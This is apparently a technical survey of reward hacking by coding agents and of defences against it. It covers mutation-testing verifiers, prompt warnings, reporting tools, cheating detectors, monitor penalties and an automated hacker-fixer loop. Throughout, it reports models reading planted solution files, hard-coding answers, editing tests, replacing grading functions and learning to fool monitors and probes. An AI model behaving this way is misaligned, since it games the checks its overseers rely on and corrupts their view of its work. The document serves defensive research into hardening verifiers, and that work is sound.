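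Mutation tools treat such cases differently. According to *Mutant states and metrics*, the widely used tool Stryker counts a timeout as a detection because tests that never finish would also show up in a CI pipeline. Stryker leaves a mutant out of the score if it fails to compile or if running the tests ends in an error instead of a failed test. muttest, a tool for R, counts errors as detections, according to its guide *Reading mutation results and strengthening tests*. Both rules suit a developer who wants to know whether the team would notice a fault, but neither is safe as a reward without further checks. Even under Stryker's rule, some crashes count as detections, because test programs commonly report a test as failed when the code it calls crashes.

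The fix is to give credit only when a check on the program's behaviour fails. The builder can first run trusted tests on the mutants and drop those that only crash or hang. In the prime example, this removes mutants 5 and 6. Both columns of the table exclude the equivalent mutant.

| Tests | Crashes and timeouts count | Mutants 5 and 6 removed |
|---|---|---|
| Call the function on the five numbers but check nothing | 2 of 6 (33%) | 0 of 4 (0%) |
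| The five checks | 5 of 6 (83%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| The five checks and one for 9 | 6 of 6 (100%) | 4 of 4 (100%) |

The stricter rule loses some information, because a real fault may well cause a crash. If the task requires code that resists crashes, the trusted tests can catch a crash and report it as a failed check, and the instruction can require the agent's tests to do the same.

### Code left out of the count

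A tool can score only the mutants it creates and runs. Stryker's *Frequently Asked Questions* recommends mutating only the necessary files to save time, and users can also set the tool to ignore certain kinds of mutant, which then don't count against the score. An agent that can edit the settings could therefore raise its score by excluding code it has tested badly.

A mutation score can also leave out untested code without any change to the settings. Stryker's main score counts mutants that no test reaches as undetected, but it also reports a second score that excludes them. Suppose a program has 100 mutants, and the agent's tests reach 20 of them and detect 18. The main score is 18%, but the score for covered code is 90%. The muttest score also omits mutants that no test covers.

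A verifier should use the main score, calculated from a list of files and mutants that the builder set before the run. The settings belong with the pipeline files that an agent can't change without approval. Some exclusions are reasonable, such as generated code, so someone has to review the list whenever the program changes. Publishing the number of ignored mutants next to the score makes a sudden increase in that number easy to notice.

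### A narrow set of fault types

Stryker creates mutants from fixed rules, such as replacing `+` with `-`, `>` with `>=` or `true` with `false`. These rules take little compute to apply and give repeatable results, but programmers also make other kinds of mistakes, such as forgetting cases, misreading requirements and calling the wrong function. An agent trained on mutants from a fixed set of rules may learn to catch those faults and little else.

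Kiele and colleagues compared ways of making mutants that expose gaps in a small set of tests. They used short Python problems with a basic set of tests and a much larger one. A mutant counted as a success if it passed the basic set but failed the larger one.

| Source of the mutants | Success on HumanEval problems | Success on MBPP problems |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules (the tool mutmut) | 4.4% | 5.7% |
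| Language models that saw only the problem and solution | 12.2% | 23.0% |
| Language models that also saw the basic tests | 87.7% | 79.1% |

Most of the difference came from showing the model the tests, which let it target whatever they didn't check. The experiment used single functions, so the rates may be lower in large programs. Rule-based mutants still used the fewest resources overall.

Mutants can also be modeled on real bugs. Wang, Deng and colleagues built a system that finds past bugs in similar code and prompts a model to imitate them. They tested it on 1,991 real Java bugs by checking whether the tests that exposed each bug also detected the mutants. The detection rate was 92.6%, compared with 57.9% for an earlier method based on language models.

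A builder can combine mutants from several sources and keep them hidden from the agent. Each source adds work, and mutants written by a model need more screening because some don't compile and others are duplicates.

### Tests that fail on correct code

A test that always fails detects every mutant. The basic fix is to run all tests on the correct program first and discard any that fail. Egashira and colleagues do this before computing the score. They also run the tests three times and remove any whose results vary.

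*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, June 2026) found that this step matters even when nobody is trying to cheat. It examined 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks and found that the tests for 14 accepted a wrong patch. A language model then wrote new tests for 11 tasks that needed repair, and a judge model decided whether each new test would block the wrong patches. The judge approved repairs for 10 of the 11 tasks without anyone running the new tests.

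When Rajan ran the tests on the correct solutions, 65 of the 105 that gave a clear result failed. Some used the wrong import. One expected a Django function that encodes special characters to decode them. The judge identified what the tests were meant to check but missed that they didn't work. Such tests reject every honest solution along with the wrong patch.

Rajan then ran each new test on the correct solution before showing it to the judge, and asked the model for another test when one failed. This repaired 9 of the 11 tasks. Discarding the failed tests without replacing them would have repaired only three. The judge decided whether each test would block the wrong patch, so the nine repairs are not fully confirmed. A builder who already has the wrong patch can also run the test on it.

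It isn't enough for a test to pass on one correct program, because the test can be tied to that program's exact code. A test that compares the text of `primes.py` with a stored copy would pass on the original and fail on every mutant without running the function. A less extreme test might require a particular internal variable or the exact wording of an error message. These tests score well but reject other correct solutions.

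Mutant 7 is an equivalent mutant, with different text from the original but the same behaviour, so a good test must accept it. The builder can add other correct versions of `is_prime`, such as one that skips even divisors, and discard any test that rejects one of them. The verifier can also withhold the source code so that the tests can only call the function. For larger projects, *LoLBench* (2026) rejects new tests that directly use names the reference solution introduces but the task's specification doesn't mention. Its original tests detected 61% of 1,688 mutants, and adding tests under this rule raised the figure to 96%.

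Correct alternatives take work to produce, and a small set may miss an unusual but valid design. Past solutions from several models are a convenient source, provided someone has checked that they are correct.

### Using mutants to strengthen SWE-bench

The same method can improve the tests in an existing benchmark. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applied it to all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. A language model first wrote extra tests, rewrote any that depended on details of the reference fix, and added tests for lines that the others missed. It then tried to write faulty versions of the fix that would still pass. Three models voted on whether each version was equivalent to the reference fix. If a faulty version passed the tests, the system added a test to reject it. If an equivalent version failed, the system loosened the test responsible.

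The researchers then regraded 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, all from the 30 top-ranked agents. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%. At least one patch failed on 251 of the 500 tasks. Without the mutants, the added tests would have rejected patches on only 198 tasks. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first to fifth place.

In one task, agents had to change how Django passes a database password to another program. The original test used only a text password, so it accepted 25 patches that would fail if the password was a number. The new test also checks a numeric password. This is fair only if an engineer reading the task would expect numbers to work, which is harder to judge than whether the reference solution supports them.

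Yu and colleagues checked all 500 tasks by hand and found over-strict tests in 53 (10.6%), despite the automatic precautions. They corrected those tests before computing the final results. The problem is too common to leave to automated checks. The method also needs a reference solution, which a team doesn't have when it asks an agent to build something new.

The results don't show that the agents cheated. The researchers examined 100 of the rejected patches and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes.

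### A reward for good tests

Mohsin and colleagues used mutants to train a 30-billion-parameter coding model. For each bug, the model wrote a patch and a test for it. The training system then made faulty variants of the patch, using both fixed rules and a separate language model. It kept only variants that failed the benchmark's reference tests, which removed equivalent mutants and accidental correct solutions. Wrong patches from the model's other attempts at the same bug joined the set. The model never saw the reference tests. The total reward was

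R = 3.0 × correct + 1.0 × V + 0.4 × edit + 0.2 × process

Here "correct" is 1 if the patch passes the reference tests and 0 otherwise. The two small terms, each between 0 and 1, encourage the model to try different places in the code and to reproduce the bug before fixing it. V measures the quality of the test:

V = k/s + 0.5a + h

where s is the number of faulty programs and k is the number the test detects. Only a failed check counts, so a crash earns nothing. The value of a is 1 if the test detects all of them and 0 otherwise. The last term, h, is −0.5 if the test accepts the model's own wrong patch, −0.25 if it rejects a correct one, and 0 if its verdict is right.

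If the patch is correct and the test accepts it and detects six of eight faulty variants, V is 0.75 and the reward is 3.75 plus the small terms. Detecting all eight would raise V to 1.5. A wrong patch can earn at most 1.5 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 2.1, while a correct patch earns at least 2.5, so the model can't make up for a wrong patch by writing a good test.

The penalty for rejecting correct work looks too small. Under the formula as written, a test that always fails would get 1 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 1.25 for V when the patch is correct, more than the honest test that detects six of eight. The model does not appear to have learned to do this, since its tests accepted more correct patches after training. Still, it would be safer to give no credit to a test that fails on a known correct solution, as *TestSuiteBench* does.

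### What the training achieved

The researchers evaluated the model on 270 SWE-bench Verified tasks held out of training. Verifier precision is the share of patches accepted by the model's tests that the benchmark judges correct. The table compares the full reward with versions that each lack one part.

| Training | Tasks solved on the first attempt | Verifier precision |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 35.2% | 26.8% |
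| Reward for correct patches only | 39.6% | 28.5% |
| Full reward without mutants | 38.1% | 29.5% |
| Full reward, with crashes counted as detections | 39.6% | 33.0% |
| Full reward, with rule-based mutants only | 40.4% | 35.0% |
| Full reward | 43.0% | 41.7% |

Counting crashes lowered precision by almost nine points, which is the most direct evidence that the scoring rule matters. The model's median test also went from no checks before reinforcement learning to 11 afterwards.

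On a fixed set of patches, the share of wrong patches that the tests rejected rose from 73.0% to 87.4%, and the share of correct patches they accepted rose from 72% to 80%, so the tests had become more accurate, not just stricter. In another experiment, the researchers reduced the credit for individual checks that rejected correct alternatives. The tests then accepted 84% of those alternatives, up from 78%, and rejected wrong patches as often as before, so penalizing over-strict tests seems to have little downside.

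At 41.7% precision, most of the patches the tests accepted were still wrong, so a team could not rely on these tests alone to approve changes. The labels are also imperfect, because they come from the SWE-bench tests that Yu and colleagues found to be weak. The model is small by current standards and solved none of the tasks in DeepSWE, a harder benchmark.

### How much a perfect score proves

Detecting every mutant in a small sample is weak evidence that a test suite is thorough. The calculation is the same as for random test inputs: if the tests miss a share ρ of all the mutants that a generator could produce, they detect M independent mutants in a row with probability (1 − ρ)<sup>M</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit that Mohsin and colleagues use, at 95% confidence:

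ρ ≤ 1 − 0.05<sup>1/M</sup>

| Mutants tested, all detected | Upper limit on the share missed |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 32 | 8.9% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The training system made eight mutants for each patch. With that many, the tests could still miss almost a third, and lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 mutants.

The limit holds only if the tests were final before anyone generated the mutants. An agent that sees which mutants survive and revises its tests until none do has fitted the tests to that sample, much as it can fit code to visible tests. When Mohsin and colleagues trained a model with rule-based mutants alone, its tests detected every mutant on all the training tasks but only 66% of fresh mutants. With harder mutants from a strong language model, the tests detected every mutant on fewer of the training tasks (88%) but caught more of the fresh mutants (85%).

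The limit also applies only to faults like those the generator makes. The trained model's tests rejected 91% of mutants made with familiar rules, 84% of those made with new rules, 79% of those from a language model not used in training, and 74% of wrong patches written by other systems. A builder who wants to know how tests will perform on real mistakes should therefore include real wrong solutions in the final sample. Failed attempts from earlier runs are easy to get, and the builder can keep some out of training for this purpose.

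## Instructions, detectors and penalties

Even a well-hardened verifier will let some cheating through, because every test suite misses some faults and most closures are incomplete. A builder can also tell the agent not to cheat, check the record of each run for cheating, and withhold or reduce the reward when cheating is found. These measures don't remove the opportunity to cheat, so they work best in addition to the closures.

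### Telling the agent not to cheat

An instruction takes almost no effort to add and can work well. When Ludwig and colleagues named the forbidden sources in the prompt, agents tried to look up fixes far less often. But a builder can name only the shortcuts that someone has already thought of.

In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) tested how much that matters. They put a folder named `admin` into the workspace of each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, as if someone had left it there by accident. The folder held the reference solution and the grading tests, and software in the sandbox recorded every access to them. Five models attempted each task once with the original prompt and once with each of four additions to it. The vaguest addition warned of a possible "hacking vulnerability" and told the agent to avoid it. The most specific named the folder and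 forbade reading it.

| Model | No warning | General warning | Hint at a leak | Solution and test files forbidden | Folder forbidden by name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

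The general warning is the best test of whether instructions prevent unforeseen hacks, since a builder who knew about the folder would delete it. The warning roughly halved the rate at which four models opened the files, to between 12% and 25% of runs. Gemini's rate rose, but with fewer than 90 runs per prompt, the rise could be due to chance.

The exact wording can matter too. In one run, GLM-5.2 was told not to read the folder's contents. It had already run the scripts there, and reasoned that the instruction forbade only reading them. A ban should therefore state its purpose as well as the files it covers. The prompt that forbade solution and test files stated its purpose by adding that the agent should solve the task on its own.

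The first column probably overstates cheating, because the original prompt doesn't mention the files, and a note in the folder explains what they are for but doesn't forbid opening them. In one such run, Claude Opus 5 told the user it had read the tests and offered to redo the work without them. That is hard to call reward hacking, but opening the files after a warning is a much clearer case.

### A way to report faulty tests

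Banning cheating doesn't help an agent whose tests reject every honest solution. Zhong and colleagues found that letting agents flag such tasks for a person sharply reduced cheating by some models. Gomez measured how much of this kind of reduction comes from the reporting channel and how much from an instruction.

In each condition, eight models attempted nine problems with known defects five times each, for a total of 360 runs. The reporting tool let an agent describe an issue to an independent authority instead of continuing. The policy document prohibited hard-coding answers and editing test files.

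| What the agents had | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Neither tool nor policy | 23.6% |
| One sentence against cheating in the prompt | 16.9% |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% |
| Policy document | 9.7% |
| Reporting tool and policy document | 5.3% |

With both in place, six of the eight models never cheated, and the other two, both Gemini models, accounted for all 19 remaining hacks. The share of problems solved hardly changed, at 50.6% with neither and 52.5% with both. The policy alone reduced hard-coded answers from 50 runs to 12, but test edits only from 35 to 23.

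The reports also help the builder repair the tests. Agents filed 154 reports, and 153 of them correctly identified the defect. A monitoring model that read the agents' reasoning and code comments found the defect in 38.2% of the runs where the tool was available, and adding the agents' reports raised this to 48.3%. Across all conditions, the monitoring model found signs of concern about the tests in 44% of runs, but agents mentioned a problem in only 12% of their final answers.

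The prompts that introduced the tool also included the statement that reporting "is always preferable to gaming the tests", so part of the tool's effect may come from that sentence. Gomez gave the tool only to agents working on defective problems, and so did not measure how often agents would mistakenly report sound tests. Someone has to read those reports, so a builder should try the tool on sound tasks before relying on it.

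### Held-out tests, edit detection and judges

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) compared three ways of detecting cheating after a run. Agents worked on 154 hard contest problems from LiveCodeBench and could read and edit the test files. The three methods were up to ten held-out test cases per problem, a program that flagged any change to the test files, and language model judges that read the problem and the submitted code. A person then reviewed 27 solutions, mostly ones that at least one method had flagged.

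Fourteen submissions from three commercial coding agents passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one. Seven were reward hacks. Four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case, and three used a rule of thumb that worked for many inputs but not all. Three other rule-of-thumb solutions passed every visible and held-out test. Some hard-coded solutions failed even the visible tests, so a detector that examines only passing work will miss some attempted hacks.

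*Edit detection* finds changes to the test files but not the reason for them. In several runs, Gemini CLI deleted the test script after its correct solution had passed. Gabor and colleagues think it was tidying up, as it might with scripts it had written itself.

As a judge, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one solution and missed no known hacks on the 145 problems with sound tests. On the nine problems with faulty or overly strict tests, it wrongly flagged two solutions and missed two hacks. Both misses came from one problem with an incorrect test case. The judge couldn't see the test cases, so code written to match the wrong answer may have looked like an honest mistake. Builders should therefore show the judge the tests.

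The good results on clear cases come from only 12 confirmed examples, and nobody checked most of the unflagged solutions. Contest programs are also short, which makes a list of stored answers easy to spot. Gabor and colleagues note that in ImpossibleBench, judges did much worse on SWE-bench than on LiveCodeBench, and suggest that large projects with complex goals are harder to judge.

Other studies support this caution. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* found that models often mistook deliberately degraded solutions for poor engineering, even with a more directed prompt. In *BAITBENCH*, two judges agreed on 93.6% of runs, but in a small audit aimed at disputed cases, each matched the human label in only 19 of 25. They matched it in 18 of the 23 cases where they agreed, which shows that two judges can make the same mistake. The audit provides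 little evidence about ordinary runs.

### When most flags are wrong

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if cheating is rare. Let π be the share of runs that contain cheating, d the share of those runs that the detector flags, and f the share of honest runs that it flags. The share of flags that are right is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

In METR's evaluation of GPT-5, cited by Gabor and colleagues, the model cheated in 18 of 789 runs (2.3%). The detector missed 16.7% of cheating runs and flagged 4.6% of honest ones. At those rates, 230 of 10,000 runs would contain cheating, and the detector would flag 192 of them. It would also flag 449 of the 9,770 honest runs, so only 30% of its 641 flags would be correct.

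| Share of runs with cheating | Cheating runs flagged | Honest runs flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | 58 | 457 | 11% |
| 2.3% | 192 | 449 | 30% |
| 20% | 1,666 | 368 | 82% |

The same detector can therefore be good enough for a training run full of cheating and too unreliable for a benchmark where cheating is rare. Reducing false alarms helps most when cheating is rare. At a cheating rate of 2.3%, 66% of the detector's flags would be correct if it flagged only 1% of honest runs.

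A builder could also require two detectors to agree. If both had METR's error rates and their errors were independent, 89% of the joint flags would be right, but the pair would miss 31% of the cheating. The real gain would be smaller because two language models reading the same record are unlikely to make independent errors, as the *BAITBENCH* audit suggests. Combining different kinds of evidence, such as a judge's verdict and a failed held-out test, makes more sense.

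Giving every flagged run a score of zero would penalise 449 honest runs in this example. Having a person review the flagged runs takes far less work than reading all 10,000, and the builder can then withhold the reward only from confirmed cases.

### From suspicion to verdict

Microsoft automated this kind of review in two stages for *FrogNano*, its small coding agent. Simple rules first search the agent's commands, edits and claims for anything suspicious, then three language models judge the flagged runs and vote. The scheme has 17 numbered categories, which affect the decision in different ways.

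| Part in the decision | Categories | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Can support a verdict of hacking | 11 | Getting the reference fix through a hidden channel |
| Selects a run for review | 3 | Reading the project's history |
| Records a misleading report | 2 | Claiming that tests pass when no run shows it |
| Helps diagnose failures | 1 | Submitting an empty patch |

In an analysis of the final model, the rules flagged 546 of 2,499 runs, and the judges confirmed 31 of those (5.7%). That rate is poor for a verdict but acceptable for a first stage, which has to catch as much as possible using few resources. Reporting the rule matches as the rate of cheating would give 22% instead of about 1%.

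The judges receive the reference fix and a list of the hidden test files, and they must quote evidence for each accusation. If an agent changed a test, they check whether the reference fix would pass the new version. If it would, the agent was probably adapting the test to the intended behaviour. If an agent read an old commit, they compare its date with that of the starting commit. They can't return a verdict of hacking when the evidence is unclear, because the developers consider a false accusation worse than an abstention.

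The judges also decide separately whether a hack was *present* and whether it was *effective*. If an agent weakens a test that the verifier will restore, the hack is present but ineffective. Only effective hacks matter for correcting benchmark scores, but a study of the agent's conduct should count both kinds. The developers report that no hack succeeded, but their appendix describes a passing run as a confirmed effective hack, so their count of zero is doubtful.

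Failed attempts at reward hacking are also useful for training a detector. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 173,561 runs of a small model, Qwen3-8B, and labelled whether the agent tried a shortcut separately from whether the shortcut worked. If an agent deletes one failing test but another still fails, the run counts as a shortcut but not as a successful exploit. Training on the shortcut labels substantially improved detection. The first screening had missed thousands of failed attempts because it looked only at runs that passed or changed the tests.

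### Hacks planted for detection

A program can record whether an agent opened a certain file, without having to interpret what the agent did as a judge would. In their earlier work on text-based games, Roth and colleagues defined each planted hack as a function h(o, a). It equals 1 if the agent's action a, taken after observing o, triggers the hack (by opening a hidden solution file, for instance), and 0 otherwise. A misleading explanation can't change the result, because no judge is involved.

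The `admin` folder applies this method to Terminal-Bench. Every flag corresponds to a real access, but the software can't detect other kinds of cheating, so the measured rates are lower bounds for total cheating. They also poorly predict those other kinds. Four of the five models cheated on 78% to 100% of ImpossibleBench tasks but on at most 2% of *EvilGenie* problems. Of those four, GLM-5.2 opened the planted files most often but cheated least on ImpossibleBench.

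A builder can also test a judge by planting hacks in a small share of tasks, giving the judge the records without the access log, and counting how many known cases it misses. In training, a run that opens the planted file should get zero reward, because otherwise the planted hack would reward cheating.

### Penalising or discarding flagged answers

In reinforcement learning, a flag can affect what the model learns in two main ways. A penalty subtracts from the reward, which makes similar answers less likely. Screening discards the flagged answer, so the model learns nothing from it directly.

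*Steering RL Training* compares the two on Qwen3-4B, a small model, using contest problems whose grading function the model could replace. The model almost never did this before training, but when trained without a monitor, it learned to within about 100 steps and ended up cheating on 79% of evaluation problems. The researchers then tried monitors of different accuracy, with a penalty equal to the reward for a correct answer and three training runs per setup.

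With a perfect monitor, penalties kept cheating near zero and screening kept it at 0.9%. The models trained with these methods both solved more problems than one trained without the loophole. Screening was slightly less effective because it removed successful cheats but did not discourage related behaviour, such as replacing the grading function while also giving a correct answer.

Inaccurate monitors made it harder to choose between screening and penalties. Across all the monitors, cheating rose above 20% in four screening runs but only one penalty run. But penalties harmed honest learning more, because the model also learned to avoid harmless features of wrongly flagged code. With equally accurate monitors, models trained with screening solved about 2.3 percentage points more problems. Screening is risky when a monitor discards too many answers, because a few missed cheats then have a large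 influence on the small batch that remains.

### How large a penalty has to be

A follow-up study by Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, used a reward of 3 for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiles. Let P be the penalty and s the share of honest attempts that solve the problem, with d and f as before. The average rewards are then

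cheating: 3.5 − Pd

honest attempt: 0.5 + 3s − Pf

An honest attempt has a higher expected reward than cheating when P(d − f) > 3(1 − s), where P is the penalty for a flagged answer, d and f are the fractions of cheating and honest answers that the monitor flags, and s is the success rate of honest attempts. Suppose s is 35%, roughly the level when cheating became established in these experiments, and P is 3. If the monitor is right 90% of the time on both kinds of answer, the expected reward is 0.8 for cheating and 1.25 for honesty. At 70% accuracy, it is 1.4 for cheating and 0.65 for honesty, and the penalty would have to exceed 4.9 to make honesty the better choice.

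The formula also shows why hard tasks are more dangerous. If honest attempts succeeded 70% of the time, a penalty of 3 would be enough even at 70% accuracy. Wong and colleagues found that adding easier problems to the training set did reduce cheating. Raising the penalty instead has a drawback that the formula leaves out, because the model was more likely to learn to evade the monitor when the monitor dominated the reward.

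### Models that learn to get past the monitor

The calculation assumes that d stays fixed, but a model in training can learn which cheats the monitor misses. Wong and colleagues ran each setup ten times and found that the model still cheated in most runs with simple penalties from either a judge or a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal states. Cheating answers that fooled the judge were more likely to come with explanations that made them look harmless.

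The earlier study found no cheating when a probe was combined with a penalty. The results most likely differ because its probe was trained on examples of the same loophole, while the standard probe in the follow-up was trained on other kinds of data. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on cheats from their own environment, it suppressed cheating too. But in new training runs, the model's internal states still shifted in ways that lowered the probe's score.

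Random monitor errors did less harm than systematic ones. Artificial monitors that made random mistakes on 10% or 30% of answers worked at least as well as real monitors that had been equally or more accurate before training. This is because a model can learn to exploit a consistent blind spot but not a random mistake. Accuracy on a fixed set of examples is therefore a poor way to choose a monitor for training. During training, the builder should keep checking a sample of unflagged answers with held-out tests or human review, and stop the run if the share of missed cheats rises.

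Jiang and colleagues had better results with a monitor that reads the model's internal states as it writes code. With strong penalties, the share of passing solutions that relied on cheating fell from 82–91% to 1–5%, and the monitor remained accurate as the model changed. However, their prompts invited shortcuts, and without such prompts the model took one in only 0.9% of 4,000 runs. The penalties may work differently on shortcuts that the model discovers for itself.

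Penalising a model for what its visible reasoning reveals can teach it to hide its cheating instead of stopping. A builder who confirms a new kind of cheat should therefore fix the verifier first, so that the cheat earns no reward even when the monitor misses it. The builder should use penalties for cheats that no fix to the verifier can yet prevent.

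## Automated attack and repair of verifiers

Repairing a verifier by hand each time someone confirms a new cheat is practical for a few tasks but not for the thousands in a training collection. In June 2026, Zhong and colleagues automated the work with the hacker-fixer loop, in which language models attack a verifier, repair it and check the repair. Zeng and colleagues, many of them from the same team, extended it in October. Terminal-Bench's maintainers have adopted an early version of the loop to look for exploits in their tasks.

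### The steps of the loop

Before the loop starts, a model tries to solve the unmodified task. If it fails, the loop skips the task, since nobody could tell whether a later repair had made it impossible. The October version also moves the verifier into its own sandbox at this stage. Each round then has four steps:

1. *Attack.* A model called the hacker tries to earn the reward without doing the work. It gets up to three attempts, and after a failure it can read what it tried and why the verifier rejected it.
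2. *Judgement.* If an attempt earns the reward, a model decides whether it was a hack or an ordinary solution.
3. *Repair.* The fixer reads the record of the hack and changes the verifier so that the hack fails. In the October version, it can also change the sandbox and the output specification, but never the instruction.
4. *Validation.* The solver attempts the task honestly against the repaired verifier. If it passes, the next round attacks the repaired version. If it fails, the loop discards the repair and gives the fixer the error report.

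For the prime task, the hacker might submit the five-entry table. The fixer could respond by adding checks on new numbers, which an ordinary `is_prime` would still pass. If the fixer rejected any program that contains a table, it would also reject a correct function that stores a few small primes to save time. The solver would expose this mistake only if it happened to write such a function.

Zeng and colleagues therefore added two more checks to the validation step. A reviewer model compares the verifier before and after the repair, and blocks changes that weaken a check, hide the tests or alter what the task requires. The repaired verifier must also accept every honest solution stored from earlier runs. The loop adds each new honest solution the solver finds to this store.

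### Source access and shared repairs

The hacker can read the verifier's code but not change it. Access to the code lets a cheap model find flaws that a stronger model might later find without it. Zhong and colleagues recommend removing this access after the eighth of ten rounds, so that the last two rounds test the verifier against an attacker with only the information a real agent would have.

Tasks that share grading code also share its flaws. In the June version, fixers put general repairs into a common repository. When new repairs appear there, the loop skips the attack and has the other fixers adopt them. It never does this twice in a row, because otherwise a task could keep receiving repairs without ever being attacked. On 100 KernelBench tasks, the repository collected 171 changes from 45 tasks. All the repairs in the final verifier for one matrix multiplication task came from 13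 other tasks.

Sharing also spreads bad repairs, such as the KernelBench defence that disabled the standard way of compiling GPU code. On one task, a fixer noticed that this defence blocked honest solutions and narrowed it, which raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's benign solve rate from 0% to 94%. The broad version was then copied back into the task from the repository, and the rate returned to 0%.

For KernelBench, Zeng and colleagues replaced the repository with written notes. Each fixer records the attack it blocked, the assumptions behind the repair and any harm to honest solutions, and the system adds whether the repair passed validation. Other fixers can therefore also learn from rejected repairs, and anything they adapt must pass validation on their own task.

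### When the loop stops

The June version stops after ten rounds, not counting those spent copying repairs, or as soon as all three attacks in a round fail, in which case it labels the task "robust". The October version allows 15 rounds and sets two more conditions for the label. The loop must have accepted at least one repair, and no earlier attack on the current version may have earned the reward, even if the judge considered it an honest solution. Without the second condition, a few failed attacks could override earlier evidence of a flaw.

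### How many tasks are hackable

The loop grew out of a two-stage audit of five collections of terminal tasks, which Bercovich and colleagues describe. The researchers first ran more than 40,000 trials in which models tried to cheat without seeing the verifier, and found 395 candidate tasks. They then attacked the candidates more thoroughly and confirmed 331. These tasks and the records of the attacks make up the Terminal Wrench dataset. The later papers report the same 3,632 successful hacks but count the tasks differently.

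| Paper | Tasks audited | Hackable | Hackable in SETA | Hackable in Terminal-Bench 2.0 (89 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bercovich and colleagues, April | 1,860 | 331 | 241 | 14 |
| Zhong and colleagues, June | 1,968 | 323 | 238 | 13 |
| Zeng and colleagues, October | 1,860 | 409 | 238 | 47 |

The two totals for tasks audited differ because the collections overlap by 108 tasks, which the larger total counts twice. Neither paper explains why the number of hackable tasks rose from 323 to 409. The SETA figure is the same in both papers, so all 86 extra tasks come from the Terminal-Bench family. The new total also exceeds the 395 tasks on the candidate list.

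The June count is 17% of the smaller total, and the October count is 22%. It is safe to say that the true share is at least one task in six, and it is probably higher because the attackers couldn't read the verifiers.

### From 62% to 0%, and from 50% to 39%

Zhong and colleagues used a small model, Gemini 3 Flash, both to attack the verifiers and to repair them. They then tested the repaired verifiers against stronger models that had no access to the code. In some attacks, they gave the model a description of a published exploit to imitate.

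| Benchmark and attack | Attacker | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench, published exploits | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62% | 0% |
| KernelBench, published exploits | Claude Opus 4.7 | 44% | 0% |
| KernelBench, no hints | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0% |
| KernelBench, no hints | Claude Opus 4.7 | 61% | 0% |
| Terminal-Bench, published exploits | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 39% |
| Terminal-Bench, no hints | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% | 17% |

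The KernelBench result is narrower than it looks because the researchers evaluated only one task, reasoning that the basic tasks all use the same verifier. They also generated the attacks once and rescored the same programs against each version of the verifier. This is a fair test for an attacker that gets no feedback, but an agent in training learns from the reward which attempts worked. In the October study, Claude Opus 5, which could read the hardened KernelBench verifiers, still succeeded in 81.1% of attempts.

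On Terminal-Bench, the June version still ran the tests in the agent's container, so the fixers could only add checks to a machine that the agent controlled. The most successful of the eight published exploits left a program running until grading, and its success rate fell only from 87% to 73%.

Some repairs helped attackers. When the hacker couldn't read the verifier but fixers shared repairs, the success rate of published exploits rose from 42.9% to 50.7%, not counting attempts that a judge considered honest. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the hacker never found attacks like these, so the fixers didn't block them while adding scripts that the exploits could use.

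### Separation followed by repair

Zeng and colleagues ran the loop on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks using GPT-5.6-Luna, the smallest model in its family. Three stronger models then attacked the finished verifiers, with three attempts per task at each level of knowledge. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Model | Stage | Benign solve rate | Attack without sight of the verifier | Attack with hints | Attack with full source |
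|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | After separation | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | After the loop | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | Original | 90.5% | 43.5% | 88.2% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | After separation | 91.2% | 19.9% | 3.9% | 89.9% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | After the loop | 92.5% | 7.8% | 2.3% | 49.3% |
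| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Original | 80.7% | 23.2% | 23.2% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | After separation | 81.4% | 19.9% | 3.3% | 78.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | After the loop | 79.1% | 8.2% | 1.0% | 40.2% |

Separation provided most of the protection against published exploits. Once it was in place, the hints hindered attackers more than they helped, probably by directing them to flaws that no longer existed. Against a model that can read the verifier, the loop produced nearly all the improvement.

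Success per attempt understates the risk in training, where an agent may try the same task many times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded at least once in three attempts on 71.6% of the hardened tasks when it had the source code, and on 17.6% when it did not.

The same method gave different results on the other two benchmarks. These are the figures for Claude Opus 5:

| Benchmark | Stage | Benign solve rate | Attack without sight of the verifier | Attack with hints | Attack with full source |
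|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench (53 tasks) | Original | 98.7% | 93.1% | 67.9% | 98.1% |
| KernelBench | After separation | 100.0% | 3.1% | 3.8% | 92.5% |
| KernelBench | After the loop | 98.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 81.1% |
| SETA (155 tasks) | Original | 95.3% | 90.1% | 98.7% | 98.9% |
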